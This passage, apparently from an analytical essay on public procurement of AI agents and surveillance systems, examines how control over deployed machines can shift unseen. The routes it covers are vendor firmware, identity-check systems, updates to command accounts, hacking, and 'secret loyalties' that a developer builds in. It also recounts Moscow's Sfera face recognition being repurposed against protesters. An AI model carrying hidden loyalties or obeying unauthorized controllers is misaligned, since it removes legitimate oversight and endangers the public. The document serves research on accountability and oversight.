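The maintenance contract may already cover the update, as the terms of Minhang's tender for AI agents would. The city would then not need a new tender, and anyone reading the original one would still find a system with local approval. A later update could just as easily restore the ten accounts, so the original specification may show more or less local approval than the system actually has.

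The supplier might also keep some control after the sale. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) point out in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that a state can own computing hardware while depending on the vendor's firmware or on an outside system that checks users' identities. A person with access to that system could, without the owner's agreement, change whose orders the machines accept.

An attacker could also hack machines that someone else has bought, although Forethought judged in its April 2025 report on coups that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for this to make a coup possible. The report also describes secret loyalties, which a developer could build into a system long before the military starts buying it.

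The purpose of a system can also change, as it did in Moscow's metro. Officials introduced Sfera, which recognizes passengers' faces, as a faster way to pay fares. According to Sania and colleagues, by 2022 the police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some former protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun. A researcher who classified Sfera by its stated purpose would have recorded it as a modernization of ticketing.

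An update can leave indirect traces in procurement records. The buyer might pay for extra licenses for a central command platform, train a new group of operators, or amend the contract to change who accepts the supplier's work. These records would justify a closer look, but they wouldn't establish who can command the machines. For that, a researcher would need the list of accounts that can command or stop them and a log of every change to that list. Police forces have good security reasons to keep both secret.
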